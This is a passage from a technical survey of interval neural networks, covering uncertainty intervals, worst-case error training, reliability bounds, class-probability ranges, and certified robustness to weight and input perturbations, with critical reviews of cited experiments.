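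The intervals widened as more random noise was added to the measurements and the true signals. Monte Carlo dropout did not capture this noise. It measures how much the network's predictions vary, and a network that has learned to predict the average can do so consistently, however noisy the individual targets are.

The second test used CT scans with part of the range of viewing angles missing, which leaves streaks and missing edges in the image. Oala and colleagues added intervals to the last twelve layers of an ordinary network trained to repair these images. The intervals contained 76% of the true pixel values, with a standard deviation of 6 points over four training runs. They correctly predicted the direction of the error for 57% of pixels, and for 72% where the intervals were most lopsided.

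They also measured how closely interval width tracked error size. Their score divides the correlation between the two by the network's mean squared error, so that a poor network cannot score well by being uncertain everywhere. Interval weights scored 2,211 and Monte Carlo dropout 2,170, with standard deviations of 403 and 513, so the test does not show which is better. A network trained to predict its own variance scored only 190, mostly because its mean squared error was about nine times as high. All 330 test images came from a single patient.

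### Limits on computing the best bounds

Even with unlimited computing time, it may be impossible to find the best bounds for this loss when different signals produce the same measurement. Suppose the training data contain the signals 0 and 1, both with the measurement 5. For small β, the best interval at 5 is then close to [0, 1]. If the second measurement is 5.0000001 instead, sufficiently flexible bounds can equal 0 at the first measurement and 1 at the second, so both intervals have zero width. A computer that works with rounded measurements may be unable to distinguish these two cases.

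A theorem makes this precise for reconstruction problems in which the measurements do not fully determine the signal. It covers any two networks that enclose a trained one, whether or not they come from interval weights. For certain families of training sets and small enough β, no algorithm can approximate the best pair beyond a fixed accuracy on every set in the family, even if the algorithm uses random numbers and can request the data to any finite precision.

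An algorithm can therefore report near certainty where the best bounds are wide, or a wide interval where the best bounds have zero width. No general method can detect which of these errors has occurred. A tiny change to the training data can also greatly change the best bounds, and an attacker could exploit this instability. However, the theorem assumes networks that can fit any finite set of distinct points, and it does not show that ordinary training sets cause this problem.

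### The largest error over the data

Sadeghi, De Angelis and Patelli (2019), in *Efficient Training of Interval Neural Networks for Imprecise Training Data*, put an interval around the output of a network whose weights are single numbers. Despite the title, there is no weight box. In the basic version, the prediction is ŷ(x) ± h, with the same h for every input, and training seeks the smallest h for which the interval contains every target. This is the same as minimising the largest error:

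choose w to minimise the maximum of |y_i − ŷ(x_i)| over all examples i

The objective for a weight box instead takes its maximum over the networks in the box, and solving one of these problems does not solve the other. The earlier network w₂·w₁·x, which has to return x, has a largest error of zero when w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, but raising w₂ to 0.2 doubles every output. Conversely, every network in a box can have a low average loss and still make a large error on one particular example.

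Finding the largest error requires a pass through all the data at every step, so Sadeghi and colleagues use random batches. In a batch of M examples from a training set of N, the largest error has an average rank of (N + 1)/(M + 1) in the whole set. For 1,000 examples and batches of 200, that is about the fifth largest, so the interval leaves out roughly 0.5% of the training data. With batches of 20, it leaves out about 5%. Batches also make the method less sensitive to outliers. If every step used the full training set, a single wrongly recorded target could set h for every input, but with batches of 20 it appears in only one batch in fifty.

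Sadeghi and colleagues tested this on simulated data whose noise grew with the input. Training with batches of 200 gave a half-width of h = 0.015, and one of the 250 test points fell outside the interval. Batches of 20 gave h = 0.010, with five points outside. They also let the network predict a different half-width for each input, and minimised the largest error relative to that half-width. With batches of 200, two points fell outside and the average half-width dropped to 0.0097, because the single width had been wider than necessary where there was little noise.

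### How reliable the interval is

Scenario theory is one way to bound the share of future targets that will fall outside the interval. It treats each training example as a randomly drawn constraint on the solution. Usually only a few of these constraints affect the solution. For example, the points that touch the narrowest straight band around a cloud of points determine its position, and removing any other point leaves the band unchanged. The examples whose removal would change the solution are called support constraints.

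Sadeghi and colleagues cite a bound by Campi and colleagues that also applies to non-convex problems such as training a neural network. If there are N examples and s support constraints, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of future targets outside the interval is at most

1 − ( δ / (N · K) )^(1/(N − s))

where K is the number of ways to choose s examples out of N. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, ten support constraints give a limit of 6.6%, and a hundred give 31%.

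Counting the support constraints can require retraining the network N times, although a faster algorithm needs only s runs. The bound also requires the interval to contain all N training targets, which training on batches does not ensure. According to the abstract, scenario theory guarantees the reliability of the predictions, but the bounds reported for the experiments come from counting how many held-out test targets fall outside their predicted intervals.

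In one experiment, Sadeghi and colleagues predicted the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients, with an interval of ±14.6 megapascals (MPa). Of the 206 test measurements, 8 fell outside the interval. A standard calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives 99.9% confidence that the long-run share falling outside is between about 1% and 10%. The calculation works for any interval fixed before the test, including a constant margin around an ordinary network, so this guarantee does not depend on having minimised the largest error. An ordinary network had a root mean squared error of 5.85 MPa, but the experiment did not include an interval with the same coverage around its predictions, so it does not show which method gives tighter intervals.

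On a benchmark with 37 input features, 671 of 9,000 test targets (7.5%) fell outside the interval, which supports an upper limit of 8.3% on the true rate. Sadeghi and colleagues report that this is better than the limit for a network that predicts a mean and a variance. But they computed the other network's limit from its mean squared error with Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a much looser limit than a direct count. Training with batches of 200 should leave only about 0.5% of the training targets outside the interval, so the higher rate on the test data is probably due to overfitting.

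### Targets known only as ranges

A target can itself be an interval, as in Patil's measurement data. Sadeghi and colleagues then measure the error to the farther end of the target interval, so that the prediction ± h contains the whole interval. If the inputs are also intervals, their method treats the network as linear across each input interval, and the result is exact only if the network is linear there.

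*Neural network model for imprecise regression with interval dependent variables* (2022) instead describes the set of regression lines that are possible if each target may lie anywhere in its interval. The paper calls the set of these lines' predictions an expectation band. The band reflects imprecise measurement but not the scatter of individual targets around the line, so it can be narrower than a band that has to contain the data.

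For example, suppose there are three inputs, −1, 0 and 1, and each target is known to within 0.5. Ordinary least squares gives a slope of (y₃ − y₁)/2 and an intercept of (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/3, so each is known to within 0.5. Adding these two intervals gives a prediction at x = 1 that is known to within 1, which is wider than necessary because the slope and intercept depend on the same targets (the dependency problem). Written in terms of the targets, the prediction is −y₁/6 + y₂/3 + 5y₃/6, which can vary by at most 0.5 · (1/6 + 1/3 + 5/6), or about 0.67.

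The paper's training method avoids this slack by recording how each weight depends on each target. In linear regression with squared error, each gradient descent step changes the weights by an amount linear in the targets, so the recorded dependencies are exact. At the end of training, they give the exact range of every coefficient and prediction.

The method was tested on 1,599 red wines, with each quality score treated as accurate to within half a point. When alcohol content was the only input, its coefficient lay between 0.02 and 0.79, the same range as an existing exact method gave. With five chemical properties as inputs, the coefficient of alcohol ranged from −1.30 to 10.73, so the data no longer determined even its sign. The range is this wide because every score may be off in whichever direction shifts the coefficient most. Adding more wines would not average out these errors, because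 they are not assumed to be random and independent.

For networks with a hidden layer, only the output layer gets interval weights, while the hidden layer's weights come from a fit to the midpoints of the target intervals. The prediction is still linear in the output weights, so the same calculation applies. The resulting band covers refits of the output layer to other targets within the intervals. Refitting the whole network would also change the hidden layer, so the new curve could leave the band.

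The choice of loss also affects which network looks best. Among four networks trained on the concrete data with interval targets, the one with the most accurate midpoints on the test set had the least accurate endpoints. A small endpoint error can mean that the predicted interval is too narrow to reflect both the scatter and the measurement error.

### Ranges of class probabilities

In classification, each label gives the true class a probability of exactly 1 and the others 0. As Wang and colleagues point out, a loss that rewards covering such labels can make the intervals collapse to points. Their networks, called CreINNs, instead turn the range of each logit into a range of probabilities. If the logit of class k lies in [l_k, u_k] and m_j is the midpoint of the range for class j, then

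lowest probability of class k = exp(l_k) / ( exp(l_k) + Σ exp(m_j) )

highest probability of class k = exp(u_k) / ( exp(u_k) + Σ exp(m_j) )

where the sums run over the other classes. Wang and colleagues state that these ranges contain the prediction of every network in the box, but their proof keeps the other logits at their midpoints. With two classes whose logits both lie in [0, 1], the formulas give each class a probability between 0.38 and 0.62. A network with logits 0 and 1 gives the first class a probability of only 0.27. The ranges can therefore serve as an uncertainty score but not as a guarantee.

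All probability assignments that stay within these ranges and sum to 1 form a credal set, which separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and remains however much one learns, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. If the probability of the first of two classes lies in [a, b], the aleatoric uncertainty is the smaller of a and 1 − b, and the epistemic uncertainty is b − a. An ordinary network might output 0.5 both for a fair coin and under complete ignorance, but the ranges differ. A fair coin has the range [0.5, 0.5], which gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.5 and no epistemic uncertainty. Complete ignorance has the range [0, 1], which gives no aleatoric uncertainty and an epistemic uncertainty of 1.

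Wang and colleagues trained 50-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether their uncertainty was higher on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that fit no CIFAR-10 class. The detection score below is the probability that a random SVHN image gets a higher total uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is chance. Time is relative to a standard network, and the results are for single models.

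| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Detection score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 81.4% | not reported | 1 |
| CreINN | 84.2% | 0.745 | 4.6 |
| Bayesian, Flipout | 74.4% | 0.738 | 133 |
| Bayesian, local reparameterisation | 73.1% | 0.734 | 120 |
| Bayesian, function space | 79.7% | 0.711 | 8.6 |
| Bayesian, Laplace bridge | 85.7% | 0.761 | 1.4 |

The CreINN's clearest advantage is its speed over the first two Bayesian methods, which need ten weight samples for each prediction. The differences in detection are small compared with the variation between training runs. The Laplace bridge, which estimates uncertainty from an already trained standard network, was more accurate, slightly better at detection and faster than the CreINN. The CreINN scored higher on another detection measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (0.874 versus 0.859).

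In another test, the researchers discarded the most uncertain CIFAR-10 images and measured accuracy on the rest, averaged over all possible discard fractions. The standard network scored 0.950 and the CreINN 0.943, even though the CreINN was more accurate on the full test set. Interval weights did not improve the ranking of familiar images by uncertainty.

Averaging five CreINNs gave stronger results, with 87.3% accuracy and a detection score of 0.895, compared with 85.2% and 0.796 for ten standard networks with about the same total number of parameters. When detection used epistemic uncertainty alone, the scores were much closer, at 0.791 for the CreINNs and 0.783 for the standard networks. Ensembles of the function-space and Laplace bridge models scored higher, at 0.845 and 0.838. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that should rise on unfamiliar images, so these results do not show that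 interval weights capture it better than the alternatives.

### Ranges for physical models

Engineers often know a material property only as a range and need the resulting range of a stress or displacement. The correct interval then runs from the smallest to the largest output of a physical model, so it does not have to cover scattered targets. The usual approach solves two optimisation problems for each point where the output is needed. With 1,000 points and 50 optimisation steps per problem, that takes 100,000 model evaluations for every new input interval. Replacing the physical model with a surrogate neural network makes each evaluation faster but does not reduce the number of evaluations.

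*Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* compares this approach with three kinds of network that output the whole interval at once. The first is an ordinary network that takes the ends of the input intervals as separate numbers and predicts the ends of the output interval. The second passes input intervals through fixed weights, using interval bound propagation or CROWN's linear bounds. The third has interval weights. The researchers tested them on a simple one-dimensional function and on surrogates for partial differential equations. Some tests used true interval data for training, while others had only single input–output pairs, from which the researchers constructed intervals. They report that the direct methods were much more efficient than optimisation and could give accurate intervals.

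The coverage c of a prediction is its overlap with the correct interval divided by the correct interval's width. The relative width r is the predicted width divided by the correct width. The criterion r · (1 + e^(5(1 − c))) combines the two, and lower scores are better. If the correct interval is [0, 10], a perfect prediction scores 2. Predicting [0, 14] scores 2.8, and predicting [1, 12] scores 2.9, so missing a tenth of the interval is penalized about as much as 40% too much width. A prediction with no width scores 0, a better score than a perfect prediction gets, so the criterion is useful only alongside the coverage.

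The basic training loss adds the squared errors of the two endpoints and penalises a lower bound that exceeds the upper one. An alternative for bound propagation fits only the midpoint, which may help when the interval data are noisy. Its printed formula swaps the two bounds in the penalty, so it would penalise any positive width instead of crossed bounds. Fitting only midpoints can make sense with fixed weights, because the input interval and the surrogate then determine the width, but with interval weights it would leave the radii largely undetermined.

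Where underestimating a load could be dangerous, the researchers suggest replacing the squared error with an asymmetric loss:

exp(a(y − ŷ)) − a(y − ŷ) − 1

With a = 1, predicting 1 too low gives a loss of 0.72, and predicting 1 too high gives a loss of 0.37. To widen the interval at both ends, a has to be positive for the upper bound and negative for the lower bound. This makes an overly narrow interval less likely but cannot rule it out. Even the guaranteed bounds from bound propagation do not account for differences between the surrogate and the physical system.

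## Robustness compared with standard training

One can test whether interval training makes a network more robust by putting boxes of the same radius around the weights of two trained networks, one from standard training and one from interval training. Each is then scored on the accuracy of the centre network, the average accuracy of networks drawn at random from the box, the accuracy of the worst network an attacker finds in the box, and certified accuracy.

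### What a fair comparison needs

Random weight changes usually shift a neuron's value much less than an attack can. In the earlier example of a neuron with 400 inputs and a weight radius of 0.001, an attacker can shift the value by 0.4. If every weight instead changes by a random amount within the same range, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.012, roughly 35 times smaller. A network that stays accurate under random drift can therefore still lose accuracy under attack.

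The accuracy of the worst network in the box lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Suppose a standard network has 0% certified accuracy and 70% accuracy under attack, while an interval-trained network has 60% certified accuracy and 65% accuracy under attack. The worst network in the standard network's box may have any accuracy from 0% to 70%, so these figures don't show which training method is better. This reasoning assumes that the attacker must use one altered network for the whole test set. If the attacker can choose new weights for every batch, accuracy can fall below that of the worst single network, though never below certified accuracy.

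A failed certificate is weak evidence that a network is fragile. Krukowski and colleagues found that interval bounds are looser on networks from standard training, so certified accuracy favours the interval-trained network even when both are equally robust. Gowal and colleagues reduced this bias in their experiments on changed inputs by checking the networks from every training method with the same exact solver. They gave the solver ten minutes per image, used a looser method if it ran out of time, and counted the image as a failure if neither gave an answer.

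Larger weights also make a network more robust at a fixed radius. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies all the logits by the same factor and leaves every prediction unchanged. A box of radius 0.01 around the doubled weights therefore makes the same predictions as a box of radius 0.005 around the original ones. This helps if the hardware adds errors of a fixed size. If the errors grow in proportion to the weights, doubling the weights doesn't improve robustness, and the radius should be a percentage of each weight.

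### Training on a bound for changed weights

Researchers in this area first used interval arithmetic to check networks that were already trained. *Worst case analysis of weight inaccuracy effects in multilayer perceptrons* (Anguita, 1999) bounds the largest output error that rounding the weights can cause, whatever the distribution of the inputs or weights. The bound gives the smallest number of bits needed to store the weights of a given trained network.

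Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, put a bound of this kind into the training loss:

cross-entropy + λ · (bound on the shift in logit differences) + μ · (sum of weight norms)

The bound is simplest when only one layer's weights can change, each by up to ε. Let ‖z‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values of the layer's inputs. Each neuron in the layer shifts by at most ε‖z‖₁. Each later layer multiplies the largest shift by at most its largest row sum, which is the largest total of absolute weights going into any one neuron. If w_i and w_j are the last layer's weights to logits i and j, the difference between these logits shifts by at most

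ε · ‖z‖₁ · (product of the largest row sums in between) · ‖w_i − w_j‖₁

If interval bound propagation merges the logit subtraction with the last layer, its bound is at least as tight as one that uses the largest radius throughout, because it keeps a separate radius for each neuron.

When all layers can change, Tsai and colleagues add one such term per layer. They raise all earlier weights by ε (in the first layer, they raise or lower each weight to match the sign of its input) and treat the resulting inputs to each layer as the largest possible. Larger inputs are sometimes possible, because raising one neuron lowers any neuron that it feeds through a negative weight.

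For example, suppose an input of 1 feeds two hidden neurons through weights of 1. A third neuron subtracts the second from the first, so its value is 0. It feeds logit A through a weight of 1 and logit B through a weight of 0. For ε = 0.1, the printed formula limits A's lead over B to 0.2 + 0.22 + 0.044 = 0.464. But weights within the box can set the first two neurons to 1.1 and 0.9, and the third to 1.1 · 1.1 − 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.4. Final weights of 1.1 and −0.1 then give A a lead of 0.48, which exceeds that limit. The single-layer bound is sound, but the all-layer version, which the experiments use, cannot serve as a certificate.

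Tsai and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST with ε = 0.01. They attacked its weights with 200 steps of gradient ascent within the box. They compared the result with standard training and with naive adversarial weight training, which runs the attack during training and trains the network under the altered weights.

| Radius of the attack | Standard training | Adversarial weight training | Bound-based loss |
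|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 10% | 80.3% |
| 0.005 | 19.0% | 12% | 50.2% |
| 0.008 | 9.7% | 14% | 39.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 10% | 39.8% |
| 0.015 | 8.9% | 14% | 39.8% |
| 0.02 | 8.9% | 12% | 39.6% |

(The original table prints the fifth radius as 0.15, probably by mistake, since it stands between 0.01 and 0.02.)

The bound-based loss gives the highest accuracy under attack at every radius. However, its accuracy hardly changes between radii 0.008 and 0.02, although the larger box allows much larger changes to the weights. The attack may have stopped making progress, in which case a better one would find weights with lower accuracy. Adversarial weight training is near the 10% expected from guessing even at the smallest radius, so its networks probably never learned the task and are a weak baseline.

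The table doesn't include results for unaltered weights, but a similar test on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network does. Training again used ε = 0.01, but the attacks were much smaller.

| λ | No attack | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.0015 | Radius 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 58.7% | 13.1% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.0004 | 51.1% | 33.9% | 23.2% | 11.6% |
| 0.0005 | 42.7% | 38.7% | 30.2% | 11.5% |
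| 0.0006 | 38.2% | 30.2% | 24.6% | 17.6% |

At λ = 0.0005, the network loses 16 points of ordinary accuracy and gains about 26 points under the smallest attack. A larger λ lowers ordinary accuracy further and helps only against the strongest attack.

The robust MNIST network also lost less accuracy when its weights were rounded. Storing each weight in two bits lowered the standard network's accuracy by 85 points and the robust network's by 29. Robust training took 6.7 seconds per epoch instead of 5.1, a modest increase in computation.

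Results varied greatly between runs, so differences of a few points mean little. In three experiments with 1,000 training images, Tsai and colleagues compared their norm penalty with two ordinary kinds of weight decay, which penalise large weights. With the penalties switched off, all three experiments should be identical, but after training with ε = 0.05, accuracy under an attack of radius 0.001 was 68.0%, 38.3% and 65.8%. With ε = 0.01, the best accuracy under the same attack was 75.1% with their penalty and 74.7% with weight decay on the squared weights, although they conclude that only their penalty helps.

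They also prove an upper bound on the probability that some change to one layer, within the allowed radius, makes the network misclassify a new example. The bound grows with the product of the layers' weight norms, which is why the loss penalises those norms. They call the bound non-vacuous because quantities related to it fall as the training set grows, but this trend doesn't show that the bound is below 1, which it must be to be informative.

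The loss has been tested as a training method only by measuring accuracy under attack, which gives an upper limit on the accuracy of the worst network. Running interval bound propagation on the trained networks at the same radii would also give a lower limit.

### Estimating the worst case by gradient steps

Sharpness-aware minimisation (2021) and adversarial weight perturbation (2020) also train a network so that nearby weights give low loss, but their estimate of the worst loss among those weights is only a lower bound.

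At each training step, sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient. If the loss were a linear function of the weights, the move would reach the point of highest loss at distance ρ. For a box, the same linear approximation leads to a corner, where every weight is raised or lowered by its full radius according to the sign of its gradient.

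The earlier example with one uncertain bias in [−1, 1] shows how the estimates differ. The average loss is 0.127 at the centre and 0.181 at either end, and the interval loss bound is 0.313. At the centre, the gradients from the two examples cancel, so the linear approximation predicts no rise in loss. Moving the bias slightly off centre makes the gradient nonzero, and a step to the nearer end then finds the true worst case of 0.181.

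Searching for high-loss weights with gradient steps always yields an actual network, so the training loss includes no slack from loose bounds. The search distance is fixed in advance, so training cannot shrink it to zero, as it can with learned interval radii. However, the search can miss the worst weights within that distance, so it doesn't guarantee worst-case performance.

Sharpness-aware minimisation searches a ball rather than a box, so its radius can't be compared directly with the radius used in interval training. With a million weights and a radius of 0.001 for each, the corners of the box are at distance 1 from the centre, while the largest ball that fits inside the box has a radius of only 0.001.

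Adversarial weight perturbation is a defence against changed inputs. Each training step finds small input changes that raise the loss, then a weight change that raises it further on those altered inputs, and trains the network under both. Tsai and colleagues point out that their own loss instead concerns the weights that are worst for the original data. They make a similar distinction for sharpness-aware minimisation, whose theory concerns ordinary error on new data. Neither robustness to changed inputs nor low error on new data shows how the worst network in a box performs.

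In his student project, Szász compared adversarial weight perturbation with adversarial parameter propagation, his name for training on interval bounds for changed weights and inputs. He reports that on CIFAR-10, the loss rose less as the weights moved away from their trained values with the interval method than with adversarial weight perturbation.

The other results depend on his rule for narrowing the radii, which limits how much the intervals widen from layer to layer. Training improved ordinary accuracy and accuracy on attacked inputs when the rule was used, and resistance to attacks on the weights when it wasn't. This suggests a trade-off, but in his presentation slides he gives no figures and doesn't specify which network the improvements refer to. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024), which he published that year with his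 supervisor, is about verifying networks against changed inputs, where overestimation by interval arithmetic is again the main obstacle.

### Random weights

If weights vary at random, the worst network in the box may be so unlikely that it hardly matters. Training a Bayesian neural network produces a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) used weight boxes to bound the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe, meaning that every input in a given set produces an output in a given safe range.

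The method works as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and put a box around it.
2. Propagate the weight box and the set of inputs through the network together.
3. If the computed outputs all lie in the safe range, every network in the box is safe. Compute the posterior probability of the box.
4. Repeat with other boxes, and add up the probabilities of the safe ones without counting any overlap twice.

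The total is a lower bound on the probability of safety, because a box that fails the check adds nothing to it even though many of its networks may be safe. To get an upper bound, one finds boxes in which every network is unsafe and subtracts their total probability from 1.

A box has to be wide to have a high probability of containing all the weights. Suppose a network has a thousand independent, normally distributed weights. An interval of one standard deviation on either side of the mean contains a given weight with probability 0.683, so a box of such intervals contains all thousand with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁶. At three standard deviations the probability is 6.7%, and at four it is 94%. The method therefore works best when the posterior is so narrow that a box several standard deviations wide still gives tight output bounds.

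A Bayesian network usually averages its predictions over the posterior. To bound this average, Wicker and colleagues divide the weight space into sets, bound the prediction on each set, and weight each bound by the set's posterior probability. If the true class has a probability of at least 0.9 throughout sets that hold 80% of the posterior, its average probability is at least 0.72, even if the class has zero probability everywhere else.

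Wicker and colleagues applied this method to a network with 471,000 parameters that distinguishes speed limits from warning signs. For one photograph of a 50 km/h sign, the average probability of the correct class stayed at or above 0.81 for any pixel changes of up to 2/255. For a nonsense sign, they proved that neither class could reach 0.75, so the network was guaranteed to remain unsure. They obtained useful bounds for networks of this size by combining the method with adversarial training. For aircraft collision avoidance networks with about 5,000 parameters, a check took less than a second.

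These bounds hold for the posterior that the training method produced, which usually only approximates the exact one. They are stronger than earlier statistical estimates, which can be wrong with some chosen probability. The evidence for comparisons with standard training is weaker. Wicker and colleagues cite experiments in which Bayesian networks trained with an accurate sampling method tended to resist attacks better than ordinary networks, but those results don't guarantee resistance to attacks that weren't tested.

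### When a weight box also covers changed inputs

A certificate for a weight box covers only the images it was computed on, and a slightly different image can give a different result. Suppose a pixel is 0 and feeds a first-layer neuron through a weight of 100. The weight has no effect on the neuron, so the certificate can't depend on it. But raising the pixel to 0.05 adds 5 to the neuron's weighted sum, which may change the prediction.

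Still, a change in the first layer's weights can sometimes imitate a change in the input. Let W be the first layer's centre weights and x the input. Adding η to the input changes the layer's values by Wη. Adding δ to the weights changes them by δx. If some δ in the box satisfies

δx = Wη

then the rest of the network receives the same values in both cases. In a fully connected layer, each neuron has its own weights, so one can treat the neurons separately. Neuron i needs a shift of (Wη)_i, and the smallest weight changes that produce it all have the size |(Wη)_i| / ‖x‖₁. If no pixel changes by more than α, the required shift is at most α times the sum of the absolute weights into that neuron. So if the first layer has radius ε, the box can imitate every input change up to

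α = ε · ‖x‖₁ / (largest row sum of W)

If the weight box has a certificate on x, the centre network therefore classifies every input within α of x correctly.

The resulting guarantee is usually small. If an image's pixel values add up to 100, the largest row sum is 20 and ε is 0.001, then α is 0.005. Tests on MNIST commonly use changes of 0.1, which would require an ε of 0.02. In the example with a weight of 100, α is even smaller because the row sum is at least 100. A completely black image has α = 0, although intervals on the biases would allow for some change. The argument also fails for convolutional layers, because they use the same weights at every position and so cannot shift each neuron independently.

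The formula gives a proven link between the two kinds of robustness, but it applies to only one example at a time. It does not establish whether training with wide weight boxes improves resistance to changed inputs by more than this small amount. Szász reports such an improvement, though his training also included input intervals.

### Training on intervals around inputs

An interval can also be placed around the input, with each weight kept as a single number, which gives a direct guarantee for changed inputs. Gowal and colleagues train this way on a mixture of ordinary and worst-case cross-entropy. The worst-case share rises from zero to one half during training, while the input radius grows from zero to its full size. They found that the radius had to increase gradually, and that training with a larger radius than the test radius often worked better.

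The table below compares interval training with standard training and with adversarial training, which finds bad inputs by gradient ascent and trains on them. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, in per cent. A dash means the solver could not prove anything useful within the time limit.

| Images and largest pixel change | Standard | Adversarial | Interval |
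|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.4 / 72.3 / – | 99.4 / 98.7 / – | 98.9 / 97.9 / 97.8 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4 / 0.4 / – | 99.3 / 96.3 / – | 98.3 / 93.9 / 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.3 / 12.8 / – | 84.5 / 58.0 / – | 70.2 / 54.9 / 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.3 / 0 / 0 | 79.7 / 24.1 / – | 49.5 / 34.8 / 32.0 |

On MNIST, interval training lowers ordinary accuracy by at most about one point. On CIFAR-10 it lowers it by 13 points for the smaller change and 34 for the larger one. Interval training also has lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training in three of the four rows. The exception, in the last row, holds only for the network sizes in this experiment. Under a weaker attack of 20 steps, the best adversarially trained network known at the time had 47.0% accuracy, and Gowal and colleagues' largest network had 39.9%. Interval training does add a proof of robustness, and its last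 two figures are never more than five points apart.

Ordinary accuracy fell most on downsized photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Interval training against pixel changes of 1/255 lowered it from 51.2% to 16.0%, and certified accuracy was 6.1%. Adversarial training kept 48.5% ordinary accuracy and 30.0% under attack. Interval training was still fast. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for standard training, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for a method with tighter bounds.

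Mao and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the constraints that tight bounds place on the weights. In a two-layer linear network, interval bounds are exact for every input box only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that their contributions don't cancel. If no weight is zero, this greatly restricts what the network can compute. For example, if the first output rises with both of two inputs and the second output rises with the first input, then the second output must also rise with the second input. With ten inputs and ten outputs, training can freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs relating inputs to outputs. Interval training pushes networks towards this condition, and experiments on ReLU networks showed a similar effect.

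By 2023, the leading methods had stopped relying on interval bounds alone. Some propagate only a small part of the input box around an adversarial input found by an attack. Others use interval bounds in the early layers and an attack in the rest, or mix the interval and attack losses. The loss these methods minimise may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a separate verifier must certify the network after training. These methods produced looser bounds than pure interval training but better overall results. Mao and colleagues concluded that very tight interval bounds are not generally necessary for robustness. They also found that widening networks raised certified accuracy, while deepening them did not.

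The same idea extends to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues propagate the whole set of possible inputs through the controller and penalise the size of the output set. They could verify the trained controllers for input changes up to nine times as large as with standard reinforcement learning. Several verification tools gave this result, so it doesn't depend on one way of computing bounds.

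*Exploration of Interval Neural Networks for Handling Uncertainty* (Guel and Ceberio, 2026) is a small study of uncertainty rather than worst cases. Guel and Ceberio train a network with ordinary weights to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits, with an interval around every pixel. They compute the loss at both ends of the output range and minimise the midpoint. This penalises a wide range much less than the worst-case loss does. If the correct class leads by exactly 1, the cross-entropy is 0.313. If the lead can be anything from 0 to 2, the worst-case loss is 0.693 but the midpoint is only 0.410. Most versions therefore add a separate penalty on width. Guel and Ceberio judge the ranges by their midpoints, by whether width matches accuracy, and by coverage, but their abstract gives no numerical results.

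For changed inputs, both the guarantee and the loss of accuracy that comes with it are well documented. These findings do not carry over directly to changed weights. Comparing the two would require training the same network once with intervals on its inputs and once with intervals on its weights, then testing both networks against both kinds of change.

### Interval width as a warning

Interval weights can also be useful when a disturbed image fools the network, if the output range widens where the result is wrong. Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, using the interval networks of Oala and colleagues. One network removed noise from photographs and had interval weights only in its last 8 layers. The other repaired CT scans with missing viewing angles and had interval weights only in its last 12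 layers.

In the first test, they changed the input slightly so that a square of 50 × 50 pixels in the reconstruction came out wrong. They then measured the correlation between the change in interval width at each pixel and the change in the reconstruction. In the second test, they altered the input in ways that the training data did not contain. They replaced the usual noise in half of each photograph with scattered black and white pixels, and inserted the outline of a dove into each CT scan. They then measured how well the change in interval width matched the altered region. The table gives the average correlations for interval weights, Monte Carlo dropout and a network that predicts its own variance.

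| Test | Interval weights | Monte Carlo dropout | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, attack | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Photographs, unfamiliar noise | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| CT scans, attack | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| CT scans, unfamiliar shape | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Interval weights came first in three of the four tests. They led clearly on unfamiliar features. For attacks on CT scans, the difference between interval weights and predicted variance may be due to chance, because their standard deviations over three runs were 0.05 and 0.12.

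The ranges may widen partly because each layer adds the term ε|x| to the radius. If a disturbance drives some neurons to unusually large values, the range grows at the pixels they feed. A disturbance that leads to a wrong result through small values would be harder to detect this way.

Both tests compare the width on the disturbed image with the width on a clean copy of the same image. A hospital has no clean copy, so it would have to recognise an unusual width without one for comparison. The attacks also targeted only the reconstruction. Wicker and colleagues note that attackers have evaded the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian networks by targeting both the estimate and the prediction. An attacker could try the same on interval weights by seeking an input change that spoils the reconstruction while keeping the output range narrow.

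## Keeping old abilities while a network is trained further

Catastrophic forgetting can happen even with a single weight. Suppose the right class's score leads by 1 + w on an old example, with w = 0. If lowering w helps on the new task, training may move it to −2. The lead is then −1, and the network gets the old example wrong. The new task's loss doesn't include this mistake, so it provides no gradient to correct it. Freezing the network would prevent forgetting but also stop it from learning, so research on continual learning looks for methods that do well on both old and new tasks.

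### Three ways to test for forgetting

Researchers usually build a sequence of tasks by splitting up an ordinary dataset. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs, and the network trains on one pair after another. Its score is its average accuracy on all five tasks at the end. The difficulty depends on what the network has to decide:

- **Task known** (task-incremental). The tester states which pair an image comes from, so the network only chooses between two digits.
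- **Domain changes** (domain-incremental). The question stays the same, for example whether the digit is odd or even, but each task brings new digits. The tester doesn't state the task.
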